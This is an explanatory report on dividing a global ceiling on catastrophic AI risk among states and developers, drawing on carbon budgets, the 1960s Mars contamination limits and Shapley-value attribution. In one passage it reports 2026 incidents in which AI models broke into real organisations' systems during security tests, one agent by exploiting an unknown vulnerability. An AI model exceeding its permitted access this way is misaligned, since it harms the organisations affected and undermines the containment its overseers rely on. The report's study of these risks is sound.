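# Dividing a global limit on catastrophic AI risk among states and developers

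## What would be divided

A probability ceiling is an agreed upper limit on the total chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes a global catastrophe within a stated period. No such ceiling is in force anywhere. Companies in several countries build the most capable AI systems, and a disaster that began with any of them could reach everyone. If governments adopted a ceiling, someone would therefore have to decide how much of the permitted risk to allot to each country, company, AI system or year. The ceiling would then be a risk budget, a quantity that the parties divide into shares and use up.

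Governments have tried to divide global limits before. For decades they have argued over how to share the carbon dioxide that can still be emitted without exceeding a warming target. From the 1960s to the 1980s, they also divided up a limit on the probability of contaminating Mars with microbes from Earth.

### The four parts of a ceiling

A limit on catastrophic risk must specify the harm it covers, the maximum probability of that harm (such as 1 in 1,000), the period it applies to, and whose estimate decides whether the parties have complied. Changing any of these changes which activities count against the limit, and therefore who needs a share of it.

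Definitions of catastrophic harm differ widely. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), two state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, treat a risk as catastrophic if it could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale intangible harm, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. An economist's model of limits on AI development, in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), counts only an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

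At the lowest of these thresholds, a single AI-assisted attack on a power grid could count. Thousands of firms that use AI would then draw on the budget, and nearly every country would want a share. If only loss of control counts, a handful of developers probably account for almost all of the risk, and most states have little to bargain over. If the threshold is set in money, the ceiling has to refer to marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds to what would exist without it. Anterola and colleagues work from an estimate that cybercrime without AI already costs the world about $500 billion a year, so a ceiling on yearly losses above $100 billion would be exceeded even without AI.

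The limit can be based on what society will tolerate or on what the parties think they can achieve, and the two approaches give very different numbers. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per aircraft flight-hour. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, cites that figure but proposes a vastly looser limit for AI, based on what the United States could manage alone. In its worked example, development at full speed carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover, and regulation lowers this to about 40% while the country stays ahead of China. Under the aviation standard, the parties would have very little risk to divide, whereas a 40% limit would let them continue development with some restraint.

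How much risk a percentage limit allows depends on the period it covers. Gan uses the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per month given that none has happened yet. A hazard H accumulated over time gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H), so 1% a month comes to about 11% over a year and, by the same formula, about 70% over ten years. The AI Futures Project turns its 40% into a cap of roughly 1% per month for each of three companies. That figure follows if the risk accrues over 18 months, the group's estimate for the most dangerous stretch of development at full speed. A 40% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51, which comes to just under 1% per company per month when divided among 3 companies over 18 months. If regulation stretched that stage to 30 months, the cap would have to fall to about 0.6% per month to keep the same total. A long period also affects parties that do not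 exist yet, because any part of the limit that today's developers use up is unavailable to those who start later.

The parties would also have to agree on whose estimates to use. The AI Futures Project would have the government appoint outside assessors with employee-level access to the companies, and would take a weighted average of their estimates, with the same weighting for every company. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which polled 166 experts, found general agreement that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. Choosing assessors would be harder among states, because the choice affects each party's share as well as the total. Each government would have reason to prefer an assessor who attributes less of the risk to its own country. An assessor who fears that an AI will escape human control will attribute most of the risk to whoever trains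 the strongest systems. One who fears terrorists will attribute more of it to countries whose developers publish their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone can copy these and remove the safeguards.

### What exists in late 2026

No current law or company policy fixes all four parts. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a harm but set no total probability. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and 27 countries and the European Union announced that they would define such thresholds too (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*). The companies' promise covers the risk from a given model or system, whereas a ceiling would cover all of them together. The companies also use different kinds of threshold. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's thresholds describe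 what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold describes the extra harm to expect from it.

No published scheme appears to divide a global ceiling on AI catastrophe among states. The AI Futures Project's monthly cap comes closest, but it applies to American companies. The group would like to see an international version, but its proposal contains no national shares. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, splits a modelled global probability between two countries according to whose catastrophe comes first. This split describes where risk arises and gives neither country a right to produce any. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which the Existential Risk Observatory announced in *new ai safety treaty paper out* (2025), sets a common trigger under which states would pause AI development once AI safety institutes found the risk unacceptable. *CENTRY* (2026) uses the term "risk budget"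 on a much smaller scale, for the sum of three limits, one each on the data, hardware and models of one organisation's AI system.

### The carbon budget

Climate policy already has a global limit that people treat as a divisible quantity, the carbon budget. This is the total carbon dioxide that humanity can still emit while keeping warming below a given level with a given probability. A limit on temperature can be translated into a limit on tonnes because the long-term warming that carbon dioxide causes rises almost in proportion to the total ever emitted. Who emitted a tonne, or in which decade, matters little for the final temperature.

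*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much more carbon dioxide can be emitted under a limit of 1.5 °C. Human activity had caused 1.24 °C of warming on average over 2016–2025, and the paper projects that other pollutants will add 0.10 °C. That leaves 0.16 °C for carbon dioxide. At 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, this allows about 360 billion tonnes, counted from the middle of that decade. The paper then subtracts about 220 billion, nearly all of it already emitted by the end of 2025. These rounded figures leave about 140 billion tonnes, although the published estimate is 130 billion from the start of 2026, for a 50% chance of staying below the limit. At the current rate of emissions, this would last a little more than three years. In November 2026, the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* gave a figure of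 150 billion tonnes and projected emissions of 43.3 billion for the year.

The carbon budget also depends on a chosen probability, and it shrinks drastically when that probability is stricter. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) estimates that only 30 billion tonnes remain for an 83% chance of staying below 1.5 °C. The budget also changes when scientists revise their estimates. The world emitted about 42 billion tonnes in 2025, yet the estimate for a 50% chance stayed at 130 billion because a reassessment found that human-induced warming had risen less than expected. A fixed percentage of such a budget can therefore grow or shrink in tonnes even when no party has done anything.

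### How probability differs from carbon

Catastrophic AI risk differs from carbon in three ways, and the most practical difference is that it is harder to measure. Governments can calculate carbon emissions from the fuel burned, and other governments can check the result. Forster and colleagues put the uncertainty in global fossil emissions at about 8% either way. No instrument can measure a 1% chance of catastrophe. A bad estimate would also take a long time to correct from experience. If the true risk over ten years were 10%, nine decades in ten would still pass without a disaster, and in those decades a state that had greatly exceeded its share would look the same as one that had kept to it.

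Tonnes of emissions can also be added across countries, but whether countries' shares of a catastrophic risk can be added to give a total depends on how the risks are connected. Two countries whose systems share the same flaw, for example, do not have two separate risks.

A tonne of carbon dioxide also goes on warming the planet after its release, whereas a risk that passes without harm may leave nothing behind. If a developer trains a system that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe and none occurs, it is unclear whether the developer has permanently used up part of the budget. The answer depends partly on the kind of danger. Gan separates step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, from state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given capability in use. Step hazard ends when the advance is complete, while state hazard continues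 for as long as the model runs. In Gan's model, safety research lowers the hazard of every later system, so a given step can become less dangerous if developers take it later. Delaying the release of a tonne of carbon dioxide does not reduce its warming effect in this way.

### Whether the world is already over the limit

To divide a budget, the parties need some idea of how much risk they already produce. Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts using a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and sees one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. They ran three rounds in late 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. The study covered 24 domains of risk, from loss of privacy to AI-assisted weapons, and the experts rated only the domains they knew. For each domain, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity. The highest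 level, catastrophe, meant a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or an equivalent.

If governments and companies carry on as they are, the chance of catastrophe by 2030 is at least 10% in 18 of the 24 domains, by the panel's average estimate. It is highest, at 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. If they take practical, cost-effective precautions, the estimate is still above 10% in five domains and above 5% in all 24. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also presents these results for general readers.

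These figures cannot be added to give a total risk. Twenty-four risks of 5% would sum to 120%, and the domains overlap. For example, an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs in two of them. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance that at least one catastrophe happens, but it cannot be lower than the chance of the most likely single catastrophe. Taken at face value, the panel's answers therefore imply a chance of at least 21.5% within five years.

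There are good reasons not to take these figures at face value. Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of belief, and note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. Some of the panel had nominated themselves. Forecasting tournaments that the study cites gave probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for a far worse event, with a threshold of 800 million deaths. These estimates are lower both because the definition is stricter and because different people made them, and the published figures do not show how much of the gap is due to each.

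A more radical objection is that policy should not use such numbers at all. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes this objection to estimates of the risk of human extinction. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents because they have records of many similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk of asteroid impacts because they have physical theory and records of smaller impacts. Forecasters of extinction from AI have no comparable past events and no theory to calculate from, so they rely on personal judgement. In one long tournament, the high end of the AI experts' estimates was at least 100 times the low end of the best general forecasters' estimates.

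Track records cannot settle which forecasters are right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never gives a number below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the first is better. Someone who exaggerates rare dangers could therefore go undetected indefinitely. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a state that restricts people owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept, above all when the burdens fall unevenly. Dividing risk among countries would, almost by design, burden some more than others.

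The argument does not show that the risk is small, and it is weaker for smaller harms. Anterola and colleagues were able to build a rough model of expected losses from AI-assisted cybercrime because crime surveys and controlled tests exist, though many of the model's inputs are their own illustrative guesses. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too limited to support any number. So the harms that people can estimate best are mostly not the ones a global ceiling is meant to limit.

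Raman and colleagues accept that estimates for rare disasters give a broad range rather than a clear cutoff, and still recommend thresholds with generous safety margins. This is reasonable for a limit that applies equally to everyone, but it helps much less with dividing a global limit, because a safety margin does not determine whose share should shrink.

The disagreement matters because it affects whether the parties would be dividing cuts or an allowance. Suppose the ceiling is 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%. If the Delphi panel is right, the risk is more than 200 times the ceiling, and would still be more than 100 times the ceiling with the precautions in place, so the parties would be dividing cuts. If the risk is 0.01%, the bottom of the tournament range, nine-tenths of the budget would be free to allocate. Carbon negotiators may come to face a similar problem, since a carbon budget can turn negative.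 But a catastrophe that has already happened can't be undone, whereas Forster and colleagues note that removing carbon dioxide from the air could bring temperatures back down, at least after a small overshoot.

### An example with three blocs

A hypothetical example makes the rival division rules easier to compare. Three blocs share a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 on the risk of an AI catastrophe over ten years. Their populations are close to those of the United States, China and the rest of the world, but the risk percentages are made up.

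| Bloc | Population | Share of world population | Share of present risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 billion | 4% | 60% |
| B | 1.4 billion | 17% | 30% |
| Rest of the world | 6.35 billion | 78% | 10% |

Bloc A produces about 109 times as much risk per person as the rest of the world, so dividing the limit according to present risk will give very different results from dividing it according to population. The percentages are meaningful only if risk can be traced to its source and the risks from all sources add up to the total.

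The table does not show how large the present risk is. If it were 1 in 2,000 over the ten years, the three blocs together would be using half of the budget and could bargain over the other half. If it were 1 in 10, they would have to eliminate 99% of the risk. In that case, even if Bloc A and Bloc B stopped producing any risk, the world would still be over the limit, because the remaining countries' tenth of the total would be a risk of 1 in 100, ten times the limit.

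## When separate risks add up to a total

The three-bloc example assumes that the blocs' risks add up to the world's risk, which is true only under certain conditions. Otherwise, the world could exceed the ceiling even if every party kept to its share, or the parties could restrain themselves far more than the ceiling requires.

### The addition rule

Suppose that n sources could each cause a catastrophe, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ. Suppose also that they are independent, meaning that learning how one risk turned out would not change the probability of any other. Source i causes no catastrophe with probability 1 − pᵢ, and multiplying these terms together gives the chance that none of the sources does. The chance of at least one catastrophe is the remainder:

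P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

For two sources, this comes to p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂. When both probabilities are small, p₁p₂ is tiny, so the total is almost exactly the sum. If the three blocs used the whole ceiling of 1 in 1,000 in proportion to their present risks, they would pose risks of 6, 3 and 1 in 10,000. The sum is 10 in 10,000 and the exact total is 9.997 in 10,000, a difference no assessor could detect.

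Adding probabilities overstates the combined risk when the total is large. If the Delphi study's 24 domains each carried an independent risk of 5%, the total would be 71%, not 120%. Parties with a ceiling as high as the AI Futures Project's 40% could divide the cumulative hazard instead, since the hazards of independent sources add exactly, however large they are. Two independent risks of 20% have hazards of 0.223 each, and the combined hazard of 0.446 converts back to a probability of 36%.

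Most real risks are not independent, but their sum is still an upper bound on the total risk. The chance that at least one of two events happens equals the sum of their probabilities minus the chance that both happen, which cannot be negative. The total also cannot be lower than the largest single risk. So if the blocs pose risks of 6, 3 and 1 in 10,000, the world's risk is between 6 and 10 in 10,000, however the three are related. A global ceiling can therefore be divided without anyone knowing how the risks are related. If the shares add up to the ceiling and everyone keeps to them, the total stays within it.

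The guarantee holds only if each party's probability covers every catastrophe that the party takes part in, including those that also require another party. If a disaster requires both A's system and B's, and each government leaves it out of its own estimate because it attributes the disaster to the other, the true total risk can exceed the sum of the estimates.

### A worked precedent from 1967

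Space engineers used the addition rule to control the risk of infecting Mars with microbes from Earth. Chamberlain (1967), in *The Voyager Planetary Quarantine Model*, set it out for a Mars mission that NASA was planning for 1973 (not the later Voyager probes). The project's goal was a very low probability that the mission would spread terrestrial life across the planet before 1985. Chamberlain assumed n independent sources of infection, where source i has probability pᵢ, and a limit Q. Chamberlain required the product of the (1 − pᵢ) terms to be at least 1 − Q, then dropped the negligible products of the pᵢ, which left the requirement that the individual probabilities sum to no more than Q.

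The memorandum arranged these sources as a tree. At the top, the limit covered the launch rocket and two planetary vehicles. Each of these branched into parts, and each part into ways of carrying a microbe to Mars, such as a crash, debris from an explosion, leaked propellant or exhaust gas. Engineers could allot probabilities from the top down or add up estimates from the bottom. Some risks belonged to no single part, such as loose hardware flying off towards Mars when two rocket stages separated, and Chamberlain assigned half of that risk to each stage. A treaty on AI could use the same tree structure, with states on the upper branches and developers and systems further down.

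Chamberlain acknowledged that, at such small probabilities, nobody could afford enough tests to confirm the estimates. He also conceded that the chance of the engineers having overlooked an important cause might be larger than the small allowances they had set aside for unidentified causes. He replied that a model is still worth using to work towards compliance, even if it cannot be used to prove it. This is a good argument for one agency that wants to avoid an accident, but it would be weaker between rival states, because each gives something up on the understanding that the other has really reduced its risk.

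### Why dependence matters

Six years later, in *The Probabilistic Structure of Planetary Contamination Models*, Harrison and North (1973) of the Stanford Research Institute challenged the assumption of independence. NASA's planning relied on a formula by Carl Sagan and Sidney Coleman, which multiplied the expected number of microbes released on Mars by the chance that a single microbe would survive and spread. Harrison and North pointed out that this treats each microbe's fate as independent of the others. But scientists were unsure whether a microbe could survive mainly because they were unsure about conditions on Mars. If the first thousand microbes died, that would be evidence that the planet was hostile, so the next one should be expected to die too.

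In their extreme case, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that Mars is so hospitable that any microbe will thrive, and otherwise it is so hostile that none can. A single microbe then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contaminating the planet, and so do a thousand microbes together. If each microbe's chance were independent of the others, the thousand together would have about a 9.5% chance.

Harrison and North made the same point with a tack dropped on a flat floor. Three people agree that it has a one-half chance of landing "heads", but for different reasons. The first has tossed this tack for months and knows that it lands heads half the time, so treats the tosses as independent and gives ten heads in a row a probability of about 0.1%. The second has heard that the tack always lands the same way, but not which way, and gives ten heads a probability of 50%. The third doesn't know how the tack is biased,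 considers every long-run frequency of heads equally likely, and gives ten heads a probability of about 9%.

In the comparison with Mars, heads stands for a microbe that dies and tails for one that contaminates the planet, so the three people put the chance of at least one contamination at 99.9%, 50% and 91%. Dependence lowers the total because the bad outcomes tend to occur together, which raises the chance that none occurs. Dependence can come from an assessor's uncertainty as well as from a physical connection. The tosses do not affect one another, yet they are dependent for anyone who is unsure about the tack. Two assessors could therefore agree on the risk from every AI developer and still disagree about the total risk to the world.

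AI developers could be in a similar position. Suppose ten developers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and the limit on their combined risk is 10 in 10,000. If the risks are independent, the developers use the whole limit. The total is lower if all ten use the same training method and the danger comes entirely from a hidden flaw in it. If the flaw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of existing and would give each developer a separate 1 in 10 chance of causing a catastrophe, each developer's risk is still 1 in 10,000, but the total is 6.5 in 10,000. If the flaw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of existing and would certainly lead all ten to catastrophe, the total is only 1 in 10,000, so nine-tenths of the limit is unused even though every developer has used its full share.

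If ten developers share a flaw that would make them all fail together, fixed shares would leave part of the global risk limit unused, but a treaty that tried to reallocate the unused part would create other problems. An eleventh developer with the same flaw would add nothing to the chance of at least one catastrophe, while a newcomer with an original method and the same individual risk would add its full 1 in 10,000. A ceiling on that chance would therefore give developers an incentive to copy one another. It would also ignore that ten simultaneous failures could be worse than one, because no sound system would be left to help contain the damage.

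### How alike AI systems are

There is good evidence that AI models share weaknesses, although it comes from ordinary mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The rate was 60% among 71 models on one leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when their developers and designs differed.

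The product rule fails in a hiring simulation from the same study. Twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants independently, 0.3% would have got no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Shared error does not account for the whole gap, because any sensible ranking would place weaker applicants low. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

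None of this measures the correlation between catastrophes. Two models could choose the same wrong answer on an exam yet behave quite differently when they have a chance to escape human control.

Risks at different developers can also share an outside cause. In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Fortune (2026) reported that an outside testing firm, Irregular, had mistakenly given Meta's model internet access. eWeek's *Claude AI Models Compromised Real Systems After Test Environment Was Misconfigured* (2026) traced Anthropic's incidents to a configuration error that also involved Irregular, and a news report quoted by Willison (2026) linked Google's incidents to a test by the same firm. OpenAI's agent instead reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, according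 to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). These break-ins were far from catastrophic, but they show how one supplier's mistake can create a risk at several developers at once. A budget that lists only developers has no obvious place to record this kind of shared risk.

Dependence has the opposite effect inside a single system, where it raises the risk. Developers often stack several safeguards so that a disaster happens only if all of them fail. Three independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in 1,000. If the same weakness defeats all three, they fail together one time in ten. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven alignment techniques against seven ways of failing because extra layers add no protection if they all fail under the same conditions. An assessor who wrongly assumes independence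 could overstate the world's total for given individual risks and also understate each developer's risk a hundredfold. The second mistake is much more dangerous, and no rule for adding shares would correct it.

Harrison and North recommended modelling the shared unknown explicitly. For Mars, experts would first judge whether usable water existed and where the craft might land, then estimate a microbe's chances under each set of conditions. For AI, experts could first estimate the chance that a common training method is flawed, then each developer's risk with and without the flaw. This also replaces one very small probability with a chain of larger ones, which people judge better. That is more important when a limit is divided, because splitting a limit of 1 in 1,000 among ten parties means judging risks of about 1 in 10,000.

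The parties could also adopt the plain sum as an accounting rule and accept that it overstates the total. Harrison and North remarked that NASA's methods were adequate if the spacefaring nations had only meant to limit the number that the Sagan–Coleman formula produced, but that this number was then an index with no special meaning outside the agreement. For AI this may be the better choice. If the parties enlarge their shares because they believe the risks come from a common flaw, and the risks turn out to be independent, ten developers could exceed the ceiling almost tenfold. Using the sum when the risks are dependent would instead make the parties forgo some development that they could safely have allowed.

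### Risk that arises between parties

The sum is a safe upper limit only if someone counts the risks that parties create together. Harrison and North raised a related question when they asked whether learning of a large release of microbes should change the estimate for each one. They thought it might, because a release of a thousand microbes instead of ten would suggest a crash, perhaps far from the planned site and nearer to polar water. Similarly, if developers released many powerful systems in one month, that would suggest they were racing and had probably tested each one less.

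In a race, each developer cuts precautions because the others do. Interacting systems pose a different problem, because they could be dangerous together even if none is dangerous alone. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, argues that separately deployed personal agents that exchange email and shared documents have the ingredients a computer worm needs.

In an invented example, developers A and B would each pose a risk of 1 in 10,000 if the other did not exist, but with both at work the total is 5 in 10,000. If the risks were independent, the total would be about 2 in 10,000, so the other 3 come from the combination. There are at least three ways to decide how much of the total each developer should answer for.

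A party's stand-alone share is the risk it would pose if no other party were present. Each developer's share is 1 in 10,000, so the shares sum to 2 in 10,000. Under a ceiling of 4 in 10,000, both developers would appear to be well within the limit even though the world's total risk exceeded it.

A party's marginal share is the amount by which the total risk would fall if that party withdrew. Without A the risk would drop from 5 to 1, so A's share is 4, and so is B's. The shares sum to 8, more than the total of 5, because both include the joint risk. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, calls this measure counterfactual impact and warns that it misleads when several parties contribute to one result. Epidemiologists have the same problem, and *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that the fractions of disease attributed to separate exposures can sum to more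 than 100%.

The Shapley value, a method from the theory of cooperative games, produces shares that sum to the actual total. Imagine the parties arriving one at a time, and record how much each adds to the risk on arrival. A party's Shapley value is its average addition over every possible order of arrival. If A comes first it adds 1, and if it comes second it adds 4, so its share is 2.5. B's share is also 2.5, and together they make 5. For n parties, with v(S) as the risk when only the group S is present and s as the number of parties in S, party i's share is

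φᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i.

The same three methods give very different results when two developers share a flaw. In the right-hand column below, each developer alone poses a risk of 1 in 10,000, and the combined risk is still 1 in 10,000 because they would fail together.

| Method | Two developers in a race (total 5) | Two developers with one flaw (total 1) |
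|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | 1 each, sum 2 | 1 each, sum 2 |
| Marginal | 4 each, sum 8 | 0 each, sum 0 |
| Shapley | 2.5 each, sum 5 | 0.5 each, sum 1 |

*All figures are in 10,000.*

Under the marginal method, neither developer with the shared flaw would be held responsible for any risk, because the withdrawal of either one alone would make the world no safer. The Shapley value avoids that result. *Dividing the expected payoff resulting from joint actions* (Dehez, 2023) also derives the Shapley value for independent parties. With two such parties, party 1's share is p₁ − ½p₁p₂, so the small overlap, p₁p₂, is split evenly.

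### Whether an even split is fair

The case for the Shapley value is that no other rule meets three conditions together: the shares sum to the total, parties that add equally to every group receive equal shares, and a party's share falls only if the harm it adds to some group falls. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, apply it to lawsuits in which several wrongdoers harm one victim. In the kinds of case they study, each wrongdoer pays at least for the harm it would have caused alone and at most for its marginal harm. For A and B in the race, each share must therefore be between 1 and 4. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) also uses the Shapley value to divide a group's blame among its members.

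These conditions do not make a split of 2.5 each fair if A started the race, because the calculation uses only the risk from A alone, B alone and both together, and those numbers are the same whoever moved first. Ferey and Dehez account for fault by giving the parties weights. If A bore three-quarters of the joint risk of 3, its share would be 1 + 2.25 = 3.25 and B's would be 1.75, which still sum to 5.

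Courts already reason this way. In Webb v Barclays Bank (England, 2001), an employee fell on the bank's badly maintained forecourt, and a hospital then negligently advised her to have her leg amputated. The court valued the harm from the fall at £53,945 and the further harm from the amputation at £112,008. It held the bank responsible for all of the harm from the fall and 25% of the further harm, because the bank's negligence had led to her being treated at the hospital. The hospital was responsible for the other 75%. The bank therefore bore the smaller share of the joint harm, even though it began the chain of events. Starting a race would likewise be one consideration among several. Others would include whether B entered only to protect itself and whether B ignored an offer from A to slow down.

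Applying this to AI would be far harder than deciding Webb. The court knew what harm had occurred and could put a price on it, while a risk budget has to divide harm that has not occurred. Ferey and Dehez concentrate on injuries that follow one another, partly because the sequence makes it easier to work out what would have happened without each wrongdoer. Racing developers act at the same time, and each can describe its own conduct as a response to the others. Assessors would also need a risk estimate for every possible group of parties, which means 7 estimates for three blocs and 1,023 for ten developers. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) offers a faster way to compute Shapley-type weights when harm spreads along a chain of parties, but assessors would still need the risk estimates.

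The Shapley value also gives a weak incentive to withdraw. If A left the race, the world's risk would fall by 4, but A's share would fall by only 2.5, and B's would drop from 2.5 to 1 even though B had done nothing. Assigning each developer its marginal 4 would give both the right incentive, but the shares would no longer sum to the total. Ferey and Dehez report a similar conflict in law, where the best deterrent can require wrongdoers to pay more in total than the damage they caused. A treaty could use shares that sum to the total to check the ceiling, and marginal figures to set fines or rewards.

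A simpler method for races is to attribute each catastrophe to the party whose system would start it. If racing raises the danger of A's system from 1 to 1.5 and of B's from 1 to 3.5, the total is 5, and there is no need to estimate what would have happened under other scenarios. This is the most practical choice when a disaster would have a clear origin. However, it understates A's responsibility if pressure from A made B careless, and it fails when a disaster emerges from the interaction between two systems. *CENTRY* meets the same problem inside one AI system. It adds its three component risks without claiming that they are independent, and relies on the rating procedure to include any interaction in the shares. In negotiations among states, that procedure would itself be in dispute.

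### Parties that make others safer

Some parties may reduce the risk that others pose, for example by supplying tools that detect AI-assisted attacks. Suppose developer A alone poses a risk of 4 in 10,000 and developer C alone poses 1 in 10,000, but C's security tools halve the risk from A. With both present, the total is 2 + 1 = 3 in 10,000. If C received full credit for the protection, A's share would be 4 and C's would be 1 − 2 = −1. The Shapley value gives A a share of 3 and C a share of 0, because it splits the credit evenly between C, which supplied the protection, and A, whose danger made it useful.

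C could reasonably object to that split, since A did nothing to earn half the credit. But giving C full credit would have the odd effect of reducing its credit when A behaves better. If A cut its own risk from 4 to 2 before the tools arrived, the same tools would prevent a risk of only 1, halving C's credit.

The larger danger is that C could use its negative share as credit to build something riskier, which would turn the safety gain back into risk. The new risk would be real even if the assessors had overestimated the protection. It would be safer to reward C with money or access to technology and keep the lower total as a safety margin for everyone.

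### A reserve for unknown causes

Chamberlain gave nearly every branch of the Voyager tree a line for unidentified causes. Each line had an estimate of zero, because there was nothing to estimate, and a separate allocation left blank for the project to fill in later. An AI treaty could also reserve part of its limit for unidentified causes. Under a ceiling of 10 in 10,000, the parties might divide 7 and hold back 3.

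A reserve would let assessors account for a newly discovered danger without reopening every national share. Such discoveries are likely. According to Fortune, Anthropic learned that its models had broken into three organisations only when it reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure. A risk register drawn up a few months earlier could easily have left out a misconfigured test at an outside firm. Because that kind of error can affect several developers at once, at least part of the reserve would have to be held in common.

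Estimates of known dangers can also change. North, Judd and Pezier (1974), in *Methodology for Assessing the Probability of Contaminating Mars*, used a more detailed model of microbes and their routes to Mars to assess NASA's Viking landers. They put the risk from each lander at 6 in a million, about a sixteenth of its allowance of 1 in 10,000, but calculated a few percent chance that further information would raise the estimate above the allowance.

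No reserve can cover an unknown risk that is larger than the limit itself. If overlooked causes carry a probability of 20 in 10,000, the world exceeds a limit of 10 in 10,000 even if every listed party stops producing risk. The parties would have to guess how large the reserve should be, and they would disagree partly because it would reduce their shares by different amounts. A reserve of 3 in 10,000 would reduce Bloc A's share by 1.8 in 10,000 if shares were based on present risk, but by only about 0.1 in 10,000 if they were based on population.

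## How a limit on contaminating Mars was divided among states

The closest precedent for dividing a limit on a probability comes from planetary protection, the effort to keep spacecraft from carrying microbes between worlds. Biologists feared that bacteria from Earth might spread on Mars and make it impossible to learn whether the planet had native life. In 1964 the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), part of the International Council of Scientific Unions, began to limit the probability of such contamination. It later gave the United States and the Soviet Union equal shares of a single total.

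### From a limit per mission to a limit per planet

At first NASA tried to rule out contamination altogether, and in 1959 it ordered staff to sterilise any payload that might hit another world. This proved unworkable because treatment harsh enough to kill every microbe could also ruin the equipment (Meltzer 2011, *When Biospheres Collide*). Engineers began to ask instead how small they could make the chance of contamination. In 1962 L. D. Jaffe of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory estimated that the best available methods could reduce the chance of a microbe surviving aboard to about 1 in 10,000. A NASA conference adopted that figure as its goal, basing it on what engineers could achieve rather than on how much risk science could tolerate.

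In May 1964, COSPAR set two limits that applied to each mission separately. A craft meant to land on a planet or enter its atmosphere had to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying even one living organism. An unsterilised craft on a flyby or in orbit could have at most a 3 in 100,000 chance of hitting the planet by accident. The numbers came from a study group in Florence. Each member gave a best estimate for every quantity in Sagan and Coleman's formula, and the group then discussed the results until it settled on a value. According to *Contamination of Mars* (Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg, 1967), the group's one Soviet member was ill and missed the discussion. Four of the eight people present were American, though Soviet representatives took part in the higher COSPAR bodies that approved the result.

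A limit on each mission does not cap the total risk, because every extra mission adds to it. COSPAR addressed this by capping the total risk to each planet at 1 in 1,000, but accounts differ on when. Hall, in *Planetary Quarantine*, dates the cap to 1964, Meltzer dates a recommendation for it to May 1966, and the National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006) gives 1969. The resolutions quoted in Stabekis's *COSPAR Policy Development Process* (2017) show that the formal date was July 1969. The 1964 resolution contains only the limits per mission, while Decision 16 of 1969 accepts the cap on total risk as COSPAR's "basic objective".

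The earlier dates mark steps towards that decision. Sagan and colleagues explain that the calculations behind the 1964 limits already aimed for a 99.9% chance of completing a large number of biological experiments before anyone contaminated Mars. In May 1966, NASA proposed a limit for the whole programme of exploration at COSPAR's meeting in Vienna, and a COSPAR subcommittee recommended 1 in 1,000 the same month. NASA adopted that figure as policy in 1967, two years before COSPAR formally accepted it.

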